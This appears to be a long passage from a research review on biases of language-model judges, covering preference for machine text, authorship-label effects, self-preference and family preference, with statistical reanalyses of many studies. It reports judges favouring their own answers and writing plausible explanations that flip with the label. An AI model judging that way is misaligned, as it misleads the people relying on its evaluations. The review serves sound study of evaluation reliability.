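*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests, with more than 94,000 judgements. Five models summarised news and how-to articles that already had human summaries of 95 to 105 words, and their summaries were about the same length. Nine small models, with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters, then read each article and judged which summary was better. A choice counted only if the judge picked the same summary when the order was reversed. Each of the nine judges rarely chose the human summary.

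The judges chose the machine's summary most often when it shared few words and phrases with the human one. As the two summaries became more alike, the judges' choices depended more on the order in which the summaries were shown. Fang and colleagues treat the first pattern as a sign of bias, but a fair judge would show it too, because any judge, whether it responds to quality or to style, has little reason to prefer one of two nearly identical summaries.

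More tellingly, judges also favoured summaries by Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models in use, over human-written ones. It seems unlikely that such a small model regularly summarises better than people do. It is possible, though, because the human summaries may have been poor or written for another purpose, and nobody asked people to compare the two.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang started with 2,245 human-written résumés from a résumé-building site, all from before generative AI was in wide use. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, each wrote their own versions and then judged them against the originals. After controlling for content quality, the researchers report a bias toward the model's own version of 67% to 82% for the major models, with GPT-4o above 80%.

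These percentages seem to be on a scale where zero is neutral, rather than shares of choices. On the same scale, Xu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as preferring its own résumés to GPT-4o's by 28%, but as a share of choices, 28% would mean that it usually preferred GPT-4o's. A bias of 67% would therefore be a stronger preference than choosing the machine's résumé 67% of the time.

Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how this could affect applicants. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. The gap was largest in fields such as sales, accounting and finance, and smaller in agriculture and the arts. These are relative increases, so a 10% chance would rise to about 12% to 16%.

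The résumés also have an advantage over the film summaries because both versions of each résumé describe the same career. But each judge compared the human version with one it had written itself, so the bias may include self-preference.

### Comparisons with no lean toward machine text

The clearest null result comes from research on search engines. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) took 4,000 pairs of a search query and a human-written passage, split equally among four relevance levels assigned by human assessors. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each passage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the relevance of both versions to the query. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave slightly more low ratings to the rewritten passages, whereas a bias toward machine-written text should have raised their ratings.

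Balog and colleagues also tested whole rankings. They put the passages in the best possible order according to the human assessors, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro evaluate that order with the original passages and with the rewritten ones. They used NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. The original passages scored higher on queries from 2019 (0.883 against 0.868) and the rewritten ones scored higher on queries from 2020 (0.825 against 0.818), but neither difference was significant.

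The second test would probably miss many biases. It uses NDCG, which compares a ranking with the best possible ranking under the same ratings, so the score could stay almost the same even if a judge rated every rewritten passage slightly higher. The ratings of the 4,000 pairs are better evidence because they would show such a shift directly.

This result contradicts the others less than it may seem to. Whether a passage answers a query depends mainly on its content, which the rewriting was supposed to preserve. The judge also rated each passage separately on a four-point scale, which may be too coarse to show a small preference. But Li and colleagues also used separate scores, and polishing raised those. The results may differ because writing quality is a fair consideration when reviewing a paper but has little bearing on whether a passage answers a query. Balog and colleagues' experiment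 used only one rewriting model and one judge, so it cannot show how far its result generalizes.

In another study, the judge mostly chose the human text. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) used a training exercise in which the learner negotiates a software contract with a simulated supplier. Professional designers had scripted the supplier's lines. Llama 3 8B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 90 similar scenarios, wrote an alternative for each of 23 turns. Thirty-eight people each saw about half of the turns and picked the reply that fitted the conversation better.

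On 20 of the 23 turns, fewer than half of the people chose the machine's reply. Its share ranged from 5% on turn 12 to 68% on turn 19. Lu and colleagues don't give an overall human share, but their figures imply that the average across turns was below 49%. This limit assumes that the machine's reply got 68% on all three turns it won and, on the other turns, the reported share where there is one and almost half where there isn't. The true average is probably well below this.

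Gemini 2.0 Flash judged each of the 23 pairs 50 times, with the replies in random order each time. How often it chose the machine's reply in each pair had a correlation of 0.656 with how often people did, so it tended to favor the machine's reply on the same turns as people. Lu and colleagues do not report how often it chose the machine's reply across all pairs in this scenario, the only one that people judged, so it is unknown whether it favored human or machine replies overall.

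They then used the judge on three other scenarios, about motivational interviewing, selling and consulting. On most turns, it chose the machine's reply less than half the time. This shows that a judge does not automatically pick machine text and will prefer a professional's reply if the machine's is weak enough. The result is not evidence of a bias toward human text, because people might have chosen the machine's reply even less often.

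The setting also favoured the human replies. The conversation followed the designers' script at every turn, so the learner's next line responded to the human reply. The researchers showed Llama 3 that next line and asked it to write a reply that would lead into it, but the reply still had to fit a conversation the designers had planned.

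## The effect of telling a judge who wrote the text

Blind comparisons hide the author because knowing who wrote a text can change a judge's verdict. Attribution bias measures this effect as how often judges choose the machine's text when the labels are swapped, minus how often they choose it when the labels are true.

### Queneau and GPT-4 under each other's names

In a preprint revised in September 2026, Haverals and Martin used 30 of Queneau's exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation. They gave GPT-4 the book's plainest version of the story, about a man on a bus, with a one-line instruction such as to retell it in Cockney dialect or without the letter "e". Evaluators then chose whether the book's version or GPT-4's better matched the named style.

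Each of the 556 people made five choices under only one labelling condition, so they could not notice the swap. Thirteen models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, made the same comparisons three times each. One label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

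| Evaluators | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels | Attribution bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | +13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | +34.3 points |

Human and model judges both favoured whichever passage was labelled as human-written, and the models did so about 2.5 times as strongly. Compared with the blind condition, true labels lowered how often the models chose the machine-written passage by 19.6 percentage points, and swapped labels raised it by 14.7.

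Haverals and Martin also report the difference as Cohen's h, which allows for the fact that a shift of a few points means more near 0% or 100% than near 50%:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ is the share under swapped labels and p₂ the share under true labels. For the models, this gives

2 arcsin √0.641 − 2 arcsin √0.298 = 1.857 − 1.155 = 0.70

For people as a group, h is 0.28. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The effect is larger for every model, from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

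In the blind condition, the models chose human-written text slightly more often than people did. The judge–human gap is −5.9 points, the opposite direction from most blind studies. The 95% intervals barely overlap (46.5% to 52.3% for models, 52.1% to 58.5% for people), but they treat every verdict as independent, and there were only 30 pairs of texts. Averaging the verdicts on each exercise first gives the gap a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the true gap could be zero. The models' attribution bias of 34.3 points is much larger than its standard error, which is about 3.4 points by the same calculation.

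Haverals and Martin read the models' even split as a sign that the two sets of texts were of comparable quality. But the split on individual pairs was often far from even. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 95% of the time for "Logical analysis" and never for "Hesitation". Swapping the labels raised GPT-4's share for "Cockney" from 23% to 90% but made almost no difference for "Hesitation".

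### Other labels and other writers

The original labels conveyed more than whether the author was human, since one named a celebrated writer and the other used the word "generated". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on models, using different labels. They also ran a larger study in which 14 models each wrote versions of all 30 exercises and judged all the models' versions against Queneau's.

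| Test on models | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels | Attribution bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Award-winning AI" against "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | +19.6 points |
| "AI-authored" against "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | +23.1 points |
| The same neutral labels, temperature zero | 50.5% | 37.4% | 61.2% | +23.8 points |
| 14 models as writers and judges | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | +25.8 points |

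The effects in the repeated tests are only 57% to 69% as large as the original, though Haverals and Martin call them comparable. With neutral labels, the effect size h falls to about 0.47. Perhaps a third of the original 34.3-point bias came from Queneau's name and the wording of the labels. The human participants saw only the original labels, so it is unknown whether models would still be 2.5 times as biased as people if both saw neutral labels. About 69% of the participants said they were unfamiliar with Queneau's book, whereas the models' training data probably included his name, which may have influenced them more.

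The larger study shows that the effect isn't limited to GPT-4's writing. Across the 196 combinations of judge and writer, attribution bias ranged from −6.7 to +70.0 points, and removing any one model left the average between 23.6 and 27.1 points.

Swapping the labels reversed the judge's choice in 32.5% of cases. Given the net shift of 25.8 points, the judge must have picked the passage labelled human both times in about 29% of cases and the one labelled AI both times in about 3%. In the remaining two-thirds, the judge chose the same text under both labellings.

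The models' explanations changed along with their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary under the true labels and called it excessive under the swapped ones. Haverals and Martin had three other models code the explanations by the criteria they used. When a judge cited vocabulary or spelling under both labellings, the criterion favoured a different text under each 31% of the time, compared with 9% for clarity. The judges wrote these explanations after choosing, so they are poor evidence of what caused the choice, but they show that a judge can give a plausible explanation for a choice influenced by the label.

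Labels affected the models' choices even when the task had a rule that anyone can check. GPT-4's attempt at a story without the letter "e" used the letter nine times. The models chose this story 29% of the time under the true labels and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often when it had the human label, with their rate falling from 39% to 18%, though each of these figures rests on fewer than 40 verdicts.

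This evidence comes from one author's retellings of one story, in translation, and from one task. Judging whether a text matches a named style is narrower than judging which text is better, and Queneau's versions are deliberately odd. An authorship label might matter less for a hotel description, because the reader has a practical purpose, or it might matter more if the reader wants to know that a person has stayed there.

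### Labels on texts scored one at a time

Several studies have attached labels to single texts instead of pairs. Their effects look much smaller.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested whether models score a text differently when only its filename changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four of Popov's own texts from 0 to 10. Each filename contained a person's name (Sergey or Chen), a model's name or no name. Compared with the average for the unnamed and "Sergey" files, files with a model's name scored 0.09 points lower with GPT and 0.20 lower with Gemini, but 0.12 higher with Claude.

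Scores for some individual documents shifted by more than those averages. Claude scored an economics answer 0.75 points higher, and a book excerpt 0.56 points lower, when the filename contained its own name instead of a rival's. Popov then repeated the test on 90 texts written by models from the same three companies. This time all three judges gave texts higher scores under human names than under model names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average.

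A difference of a tenth of a point can decide a close comparison. On Popov's own texts, 95% of GPT-6.1 Sol's repeated scores were within about 0.3 points of the average. Suppose it is equally consistent on two machine-written texts of equal merit, and a human name adds 0.11 points to one of them. If the scores vary normally, that text will get the higher score about 70% of the time, ignoring ties. Swapping the names would then change each text's share of wins by about 40 percentage points. Most pairs are less evenly matched, so the usual effect would be smaller, but effects on scores still can't be compared directly with effects on choices.

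*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tests what happens when a judge is told it is scoring its own work. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of characters, events, settings and styles. Nobody wrote the stories, so a judge had no prose style to recognise.

The models first scored the selections blind, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers found no clear self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. With those two included, the models favoured their own selections by 0.18 points.

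The researchers then paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored about equally. They presented each selection once as the judge's own and once as another language model's. The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on average, and it made no difference whether the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their blind scores, six of them gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label.

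Both of these labels imply a machine author, so a preference for human work can't explain the 0.43-point difference. The difference also suggests that some of the penalty in Haverals and Martin's first study, where the AI label always named a model other than the judge, may have been for another model's work rather than for machine work in general. Popov's results give this idea only limited support. Gemini scored texts by its own model family 0.16 points higher under the family's name than under a rival's, but the difference was only about 0.02 points for GPT and Claude.

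The effect of the "own" label also depends on the criterion. When the same ten models scored research proposals out of 10, the label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

### Agreement with a stated author's opinions

In the largest study of labels, models rated their agreement with a text, not how well it was written. For *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, including no stated author, "a person", "an LLM" and people from particular countries, for a total of 192,000 assessments.

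Attributing a statement to a language model changed agreement by less than one percentage point. Compared with the blind condition, agreement fell by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. For o3-mini it rose by 0.60, but naming a person as the author raised it by 0.67. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* quotes Spitale describing a built-in distrust of machine-generated content, which seems a strong description of effects this small. But blind agreement was usually above 90%, which left little room for a human label to raise it.

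Nationality mattered much more. When the supposed author was "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. It gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% for "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to hold the opposite view. DeepSeek was apparently rating how well the opinion fitted the author. This is a different error from rating the writing as worse, which is a reason not to treat a label's effect on agreement as evidence of its effect on judgements of quality.

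### Whether models are more biased than people

People's preference for text labelled human extends beyond literary style. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2025), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, tested it with rephrased text, news summaries and persuasive writing. Readers could not tell human and machine text apart without labels, but they favoured text labelled "Human Generated" by a preference score of over 30%. The pattern held when the labels were swapped.

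Haverals and Martin's comparison suggests that this bias is stronger in models than in people, but a study of logical reasoning found the reverse. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each person saw either the same label on every comment or no label.

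The labels made little difference to human ratings of sound comments, but the human label made people more lenient toward fallacious ones. They rated fallacious comments 3.35 on average when these were labelled as human-written, compared with 2.40 when there was no label. The AI label had almost no effect, with an average of 2.53. When GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, no difference between labels was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

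The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Nahar and colleagues used newer models and a question with a firmer standard, and their evaluators never had to choose between a text labelled human and one labelled AI. When forced to choose, a judge with no strong preference between the texts may use the labels to decide.

### Why a preference for the label is not a preference for the prose

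The earlier formula for a judge's choices helps to separate the two. Let a be the strength of the pull toward the human label. The probability of choosing the machine's text is then

with true labels: σ(δ + b − a)

with swapped labels: σ(δ + b + a)

δ is the machine text's advantage in quality, and b is the judge's bias toward machine-written text. The arguments of σ in the two expressions differ by 2a, whatever δ and b are. For Haverals and Martin's models, the shares of 29.8% and 64.1% have log-odds of −0.86 and 0.58, so a is about 0.72. For people, a is about 0.28.

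The midpoint between the two expressions, δ + b, predicts a blind share of 46.5% for the models and 54.7% for people, close to the actual 49.4% and 55.3%. The formula ignores differences between exercises, but it describes the averages fairly well.

A judge can therefore have a large a and any value of b. In the study with 14 writers, models slightly preferred machine text when blind (54.5%) but strongly favoured text labelled as human when they saw labels. Judges in Laurito and colleagues' experiments chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time when blind. If such a judge had an a of 0.72, it would still choose them about 80% of the time under true labels, and about 94% under swapped ones, which is an attribution bias of 14 points in favour of the human label.

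### Where judges see labels in practice

Most pairwise benchmarks hide who wrote each text, so attribution bias should have little effect on their results unless a text reveals its author. Other uses of judges don't always hide the author. In self-refinement, a model scores and revises a draft that the prompt may describe as its own. Essays, job applications and manuscripts often include the author's name.

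Popov gives journal screening as an example. In 2026, leading economics journals began using an AI tool, Refine.ink, to check the technical quality of papers before publication. EU law now requires AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. If a screening tool detects such a mark and passes the result to its judge, the judge no longer assesses the paper blind.

How a judge receives the label may also matter. In a small test on one document, Popov found that adding Claude's name to the filename raised the score Claude gave it from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text and filename were in the prompt. When Claude opened the document as an uploaded file, with other tools and instructions present, adding the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

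## Estimating a judge's preference for its own output

A judge that often picks its own text may be a good writer, so a count of those choices can't show self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for its own selections of story ingredients and for other models' selections. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Researchers therefore need to compare the judge's preferences with people's choices or scores, or with other judges' judgments of the same text.

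### The difference between two hit rates

In 2024 Wataoka and colleagues proposed checking how often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer, and how often it agrees when they prefer the other answer. Their measure is

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, if people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer, if people prefer that one)

The score is 0 if the judge disagrees with people equally often in both cases, 1 if it always picks its own answer, and negative if it undervalues its own answers.

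The data came from Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared answers from two models. Eight of those models, all from 2023 or earlier, judged pairs that included their own answers, with each pair presented in both orders.

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
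| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |
| Total | 2,012 | 226 | 2,238 |

When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed in 118 of 278, or 42.5%. The bias is the difference, 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520, the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, two small open models, also had clearly positive scores. The other five scores were fairly close to zero, and three of them were negative.

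The same counts look very different when the judge's choices are compared with people's. People chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs (87.6%), and GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 (89.9%), a difference of only 2.3 percentage points.

The gap and the hit rates come from the same 268 disagreements between GPT-4 and people. In 160 of them GPT-4 chose its own answer when people preferred the other one, and in 108 it chose the other answer when people preferred GPT-4's. The gap is the difference between these counts divided by all the pairs, or 52/2,238 = 2.3%. The hit rates depend on each count as a share of a different total. The 108 misses are 5.5% of the pairs in which people preferred GPT-4's answer, and the 160 are 57.6% of the pairs in which people preferred the other answer, a group one-seventh the size.

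This makes the hit-rate measure sensitive to how often people prefer the judge's answers. If GPT-4 had chosen its own answer exactly as often as people did, with 134 of the 268 disagreements going each way, its hit rates would have been 93.2% and 51.8%. Its bias score would still have been 0.41, about four-fifths of the 0.520. A second human reader, who had written none of the answers, would also score 0.41 if they chose GPT-4's answer in 87.6% of these pairs and disagreed with the first reader on 268 of them.

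The measure treats the human verdict as correct. If GPT-4's answers are usually much better, some of its 278 losses probably reflect a careless click or an unusual taste. A good judge would overrule those verdicts, and the formula would count each reversal as self-preference. If GPT-4's answer were truly better in all 2,238 pairs, a perfect judge would choose it every time and get the maximum score of 1.

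The 2.3-point gap, by contrast, can understate bias, because it can barely move a share that is already close to 90%. In the earlier formula, the shares of 87.6% and 89.9% correspond to a bias b of about 0.23, enough to raise a judge's share from 50% to 56% on evenly matched pairs. This estimate of b is probably too low, because the calculation treats all pairs as alike. The gap is about three standard errors from zero, so GPT-4 does seem to have favoured its own answers, but by much less than 0.520 suggests. Its lead over the other seven judges may be due in large part to how often people preferred its answers.

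Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to the summaries at the top of résumés. Their score is the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses its own text minus the share in which it chooses the other text. GPT-4o scored 82% against human writers, so it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time when measured quality is equal. They also asked 18 people which summaries were better. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing their own summaries over human ones even where these readers preferred the human version.

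None of the three showed a statistically significant self-preference by this standard when compared against other models' summaries. The estimate for Llama 3.3 70B against GPT-4o was 12.9%, with a 95% interval from −21.9% to 47.3%, which is too wide to rule out a strong preference in either direction.

### Adjusting a judge's scores for quality

A judge can disagree with people about its own text for reasons that have nothing to do with whose text it is. It may be generous to everyone, or it may use only the top of the scale. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use regression, which estimates several influences on a score at once, to remove such differences. Their formula for the score that judge j gives a text is

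score = α + leniencyⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ(own) + λ(family) + criterion + error

S is the score that people gave the same text, and βⱼ is how strongly the judge's scores follow it. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ is the extra score the judge gives its own text. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote the text, and λ is the extra score for such text. α is a constant, and the criterion term allows for judges scoring a criterion such as conciseness higher than people do.

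The paper illustrates this with a simulated judge for which β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the remaining terms are zero. If people give two texts 0.5 each, the judge gives another model's text 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. If the judge writes badly, and people give its text 0.3 and the other text 0.6, the judge gives them 0.49 and 0.48. Judged by these scores alone, it would seem nearly impartial, although it still adds 0.25 to the score of its own text.

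Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts, which asked for summaries or answers to open-ended questions. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on six criteria, such as completeness and helpfulness, and then the nine models scored them too.

| Self-preference (γ) | Judges |
|---|---|
| Positive | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
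| Close to zero | Claude v2, Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Negative | Llama 3 8B |

The remaining three models, Llama 3 70B and the two Mistral models, showed only small effects. Claude and GPT judges also gave extra points to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The effects are small in absolute terms, but average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that the self-preference they found is about as large as a difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could change which of the two scores higher.

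Most judges favoured their own output more on open-ended questions than on summaries, a difference the averages don't show. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output most on factual correctness. Much of Llama 3 8B's negative result arose because it scored its own output harshly on faithfulness to the source.

The regression depends on people's scores measuring quality well. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was low once corrected for chance, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. Random error in S makes the estimate of β too small, so the regression corrects too little for quality. Suppose the true β is 0.8, but noise in people's scores halves the estimate to 0.4. If a judge's own answers are 0.05 better than the others, their quality should raise the judge's scores by 0.04, but the regression would attribute only 0.02 to quality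 and the other 0.02 to self-preference.

This error would make strong writers look biased in their own favour and weak ones look biased against themselves, which is roughly the pattern in the table. The error is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the results stayed similar when the researchers replaced people's scores with the average scores of models from outside the judge's family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also kept a significant self-preference after the researchers removed the weakest models. This makes their results firmer than the others, because with the paper's 90% intervals, about one in ten unbiased judges would appear biased by chance.

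The formula also assumes that people and judges share every other preference. If a judge likes long answers more than people do and also writes long answers, the formula can count that preference for length as self-preference. Controlling for length barely changed the estimates, but formatting or tone, which the researchers did not control for, could cause the same problem.

### A matrix of writers and judges

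If several models both write and judge, other judges can take the place of people. Suppose models A and B each describe the 100 hotels, and each then chooses between every machine description and the owner's. The table shows how often they choose the machine's.

| Writer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% |
| Model B | 65% | 60% |

Judge A chooses its own descriptions 15 points more often than B's, but this isn't evidence of self-preference, because judge B prefers A's descriptions by the same margin. Judge A also chooses machine text from either writer 5 points more often than judge B does. The rate averages 70% in the two cells where a model judges its own text and 70% in the two where it judges the other model's, so the estimated self-preference is zero.

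Żatuchin used this reasoning to reanalyse the experiments by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models wrote texts and the same five chose between those texts and human ones. The formula for each cell is

y = μ + a + b + γ + error

y is the share of choices that went to the machine's text and μ is a baseline share. Here a is the writer's appeal to all judges, and b is the judge's fondness for machine text from all writers. (These are not the a and b of the earlier formulas.) The last term, γ, applies only where writer and judge are the same model. In a complete square table it equals the average of the own-text cells minus the average of the others.

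| Items | Own text | Other models' text | γ | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 0.74 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 0.14 |

The p-values come from a permutation test. If it makes no difference whether a judge wrote the text, matching judges to writers at random and treating each match as the same model should often give a γ just as large. Five judges can be matched to five writers in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. Żatuchin calculated γ for each, and 17 gave a pooled value at least as large as the real one, so p is 17/120 = 0.14. The test requires no assumption about how the errors vary, but with five models the smallest possible p-value is 1/120.

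Failing to find an effect means little unless the test could have detected one. Żatuchin's simulations show that the pooled test had an 80% chance of detecting a γ of 0.034 and a 97% chance of detecting 0.05. The test could easily have missed a premium of 3 points, but it would almost certainly have detected one of 10. The film data alone gave only a 42% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so the estimated premium of 5.4 points for films remains possible.

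By contrast, the models share a strong preference for machine-written text. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The judges showed no detectable additional preference for their own text. The model that wrote a set of texts chose them more often than any other judge did in only 4 of 15 cases, and chance alone would give 3.

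Position bias doesn't seem to have hidden a preference among judges for their own output overall. Across the four sets of texts for which Żatuchin could make the comparison, position decided 42% of items when the writer was the judge and 41% when other models judged the same texts. But when Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, position decided far more of its verdicts than of other judges'. As a result, it chose those descriptions 19.5 percentage points less often than the other judges did, although among pairs decided by content it chose them 1.9 points more often.

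Żatuchin has a commercial interest in whether models share the same taste. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he says the question matters to that business. The data are public and come from other researchers, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

The average can still hide differences between models, since one judge that favours itself can cancel out another that does the reverse. Testing more models would help more than collecting more choices from the same ones. Żatuchin gives the standard error of γ for a study with k models and n trials in each cell as

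√((s² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1))

where p is the typical share and s is the variation between cells that extra trials can't remove, about 0.037 here. With a share of 0.7, five models and 200 trials per cell, the standard error is about 2.5 points. Raising the number of trials to 1,000 reduces it only to 2.0. Ten models with 200 trials each bring it down to 1.6, with fewer trials in total.

In the résumé study, the evidence for self-preference changes when two judges' choices are compared. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries over GPT-4o's 64% of the time, which Xu and colleagues count as self-preference before they adjust for quality. But GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries over its own even more often, about 70% of the time. When DeepSeek was paired with Llama 3.3 70B, it chose its own summaries about 85% of the time, while Llama chose DeepSeek's only 53% of the time. That 31-point difference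 could be due to self-preference by either model, or Llama may have been a less discriminating judge.

Żatuchin found a much larger γ of 0.148 in a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, with a p-value of 1/24, the lowest possible with four models. The models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a database and one written by a model. A model's own passage repeats the answer it would give without any passage, so choosing that passage may reflect agreement with the content more than a preference for the prose.

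### Newer models ranking one another's answers

All five models in Żatuchin's reanalysis date from 2024 or earlier. Ansari and colleagues tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and found self-preference in every one. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each question. The measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

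rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer

On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.26. Since every judge has to use all eight ranks, a generous judge can't raise the rank of every answer.

Ranks can be converted into pairwise choices. An answer in a list of eight is compared with seven others, and moving up one place means beating one more of them, so 1.22 places equal 1.22/7, or about 17 percentage points. The table gives this conversion for each model. The outside judges' shares are calculated from the published rank biases and the judges' own shares.

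| Model | Comparisons won with itself as judge | Won with outside judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 47.5% | +42.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62.0% | +31.7 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56.0% | +17.7 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 85.5% | +13.9 points |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 19.8% | +10.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47.1% | +9.7 points |
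| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 50.5% | +9.3 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14.2% | +4.6 points |

Claude Opus 5 almost always preferred its own answer, but other judges mostly agreed with it. GPT-5.6 Sol won slightly less than half of its comparisons when other models judged and nearly nine in ten when it was the judge. The weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, still favoured its own answers a little, though it ranked most competitors above itself.

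Judges favored their own answers even when they were not told which answers were theirs. On 200 of the questions, showing the name of the model behind every answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference, but the bias was about half as large when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients.

Several differences could explain why this study found a clear self-preference and Żatuchin did not. Laurito and colleagues' experiments paired every machine text with a human one, so a shared preference for machine prose could decide most choices. In this study all the answers came from machines, so smaller preferences could have more influence. The judges are also newer. Finally, a medical answer contains decisions about what to recommend, and the model that made them will probably endorse them again as a judge.

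Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so the only standard is the other seven models' judgments. The calculation would give the same result if GPT-5.6 Sol was right about its own answers and the other models were wrong.

### Family preference

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference in four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers.

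Their September 2026 paper compares two ways of calculating the preference. The obvious way is to take a judge's support for its own family's answers and subtract its average support for other families' answers. The alternative is to take the support a family's answers get from the judge in that family and subtract the average support they get from outside judges. "Support" is the share of the judge's choices that go to a family's answers, with half a point to each side when the judge picks different answers in the two orders.

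| Family | Support from its own judge | Support its judge gives other families | Support from other judges | Same judge, different families | Same family, different judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | +5.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | +5.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |

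Comparing families under the same judge makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi perfectly fair. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, and judges from every family could see that. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers only about half its support, yet this was well above the 42.1% that they got from everyone else. With the answers held fixed, Qwen and Yi have the same family preference of 7.6 points. (The last column uses the published figures, which differ slightly from the rounded shares for Llama.)

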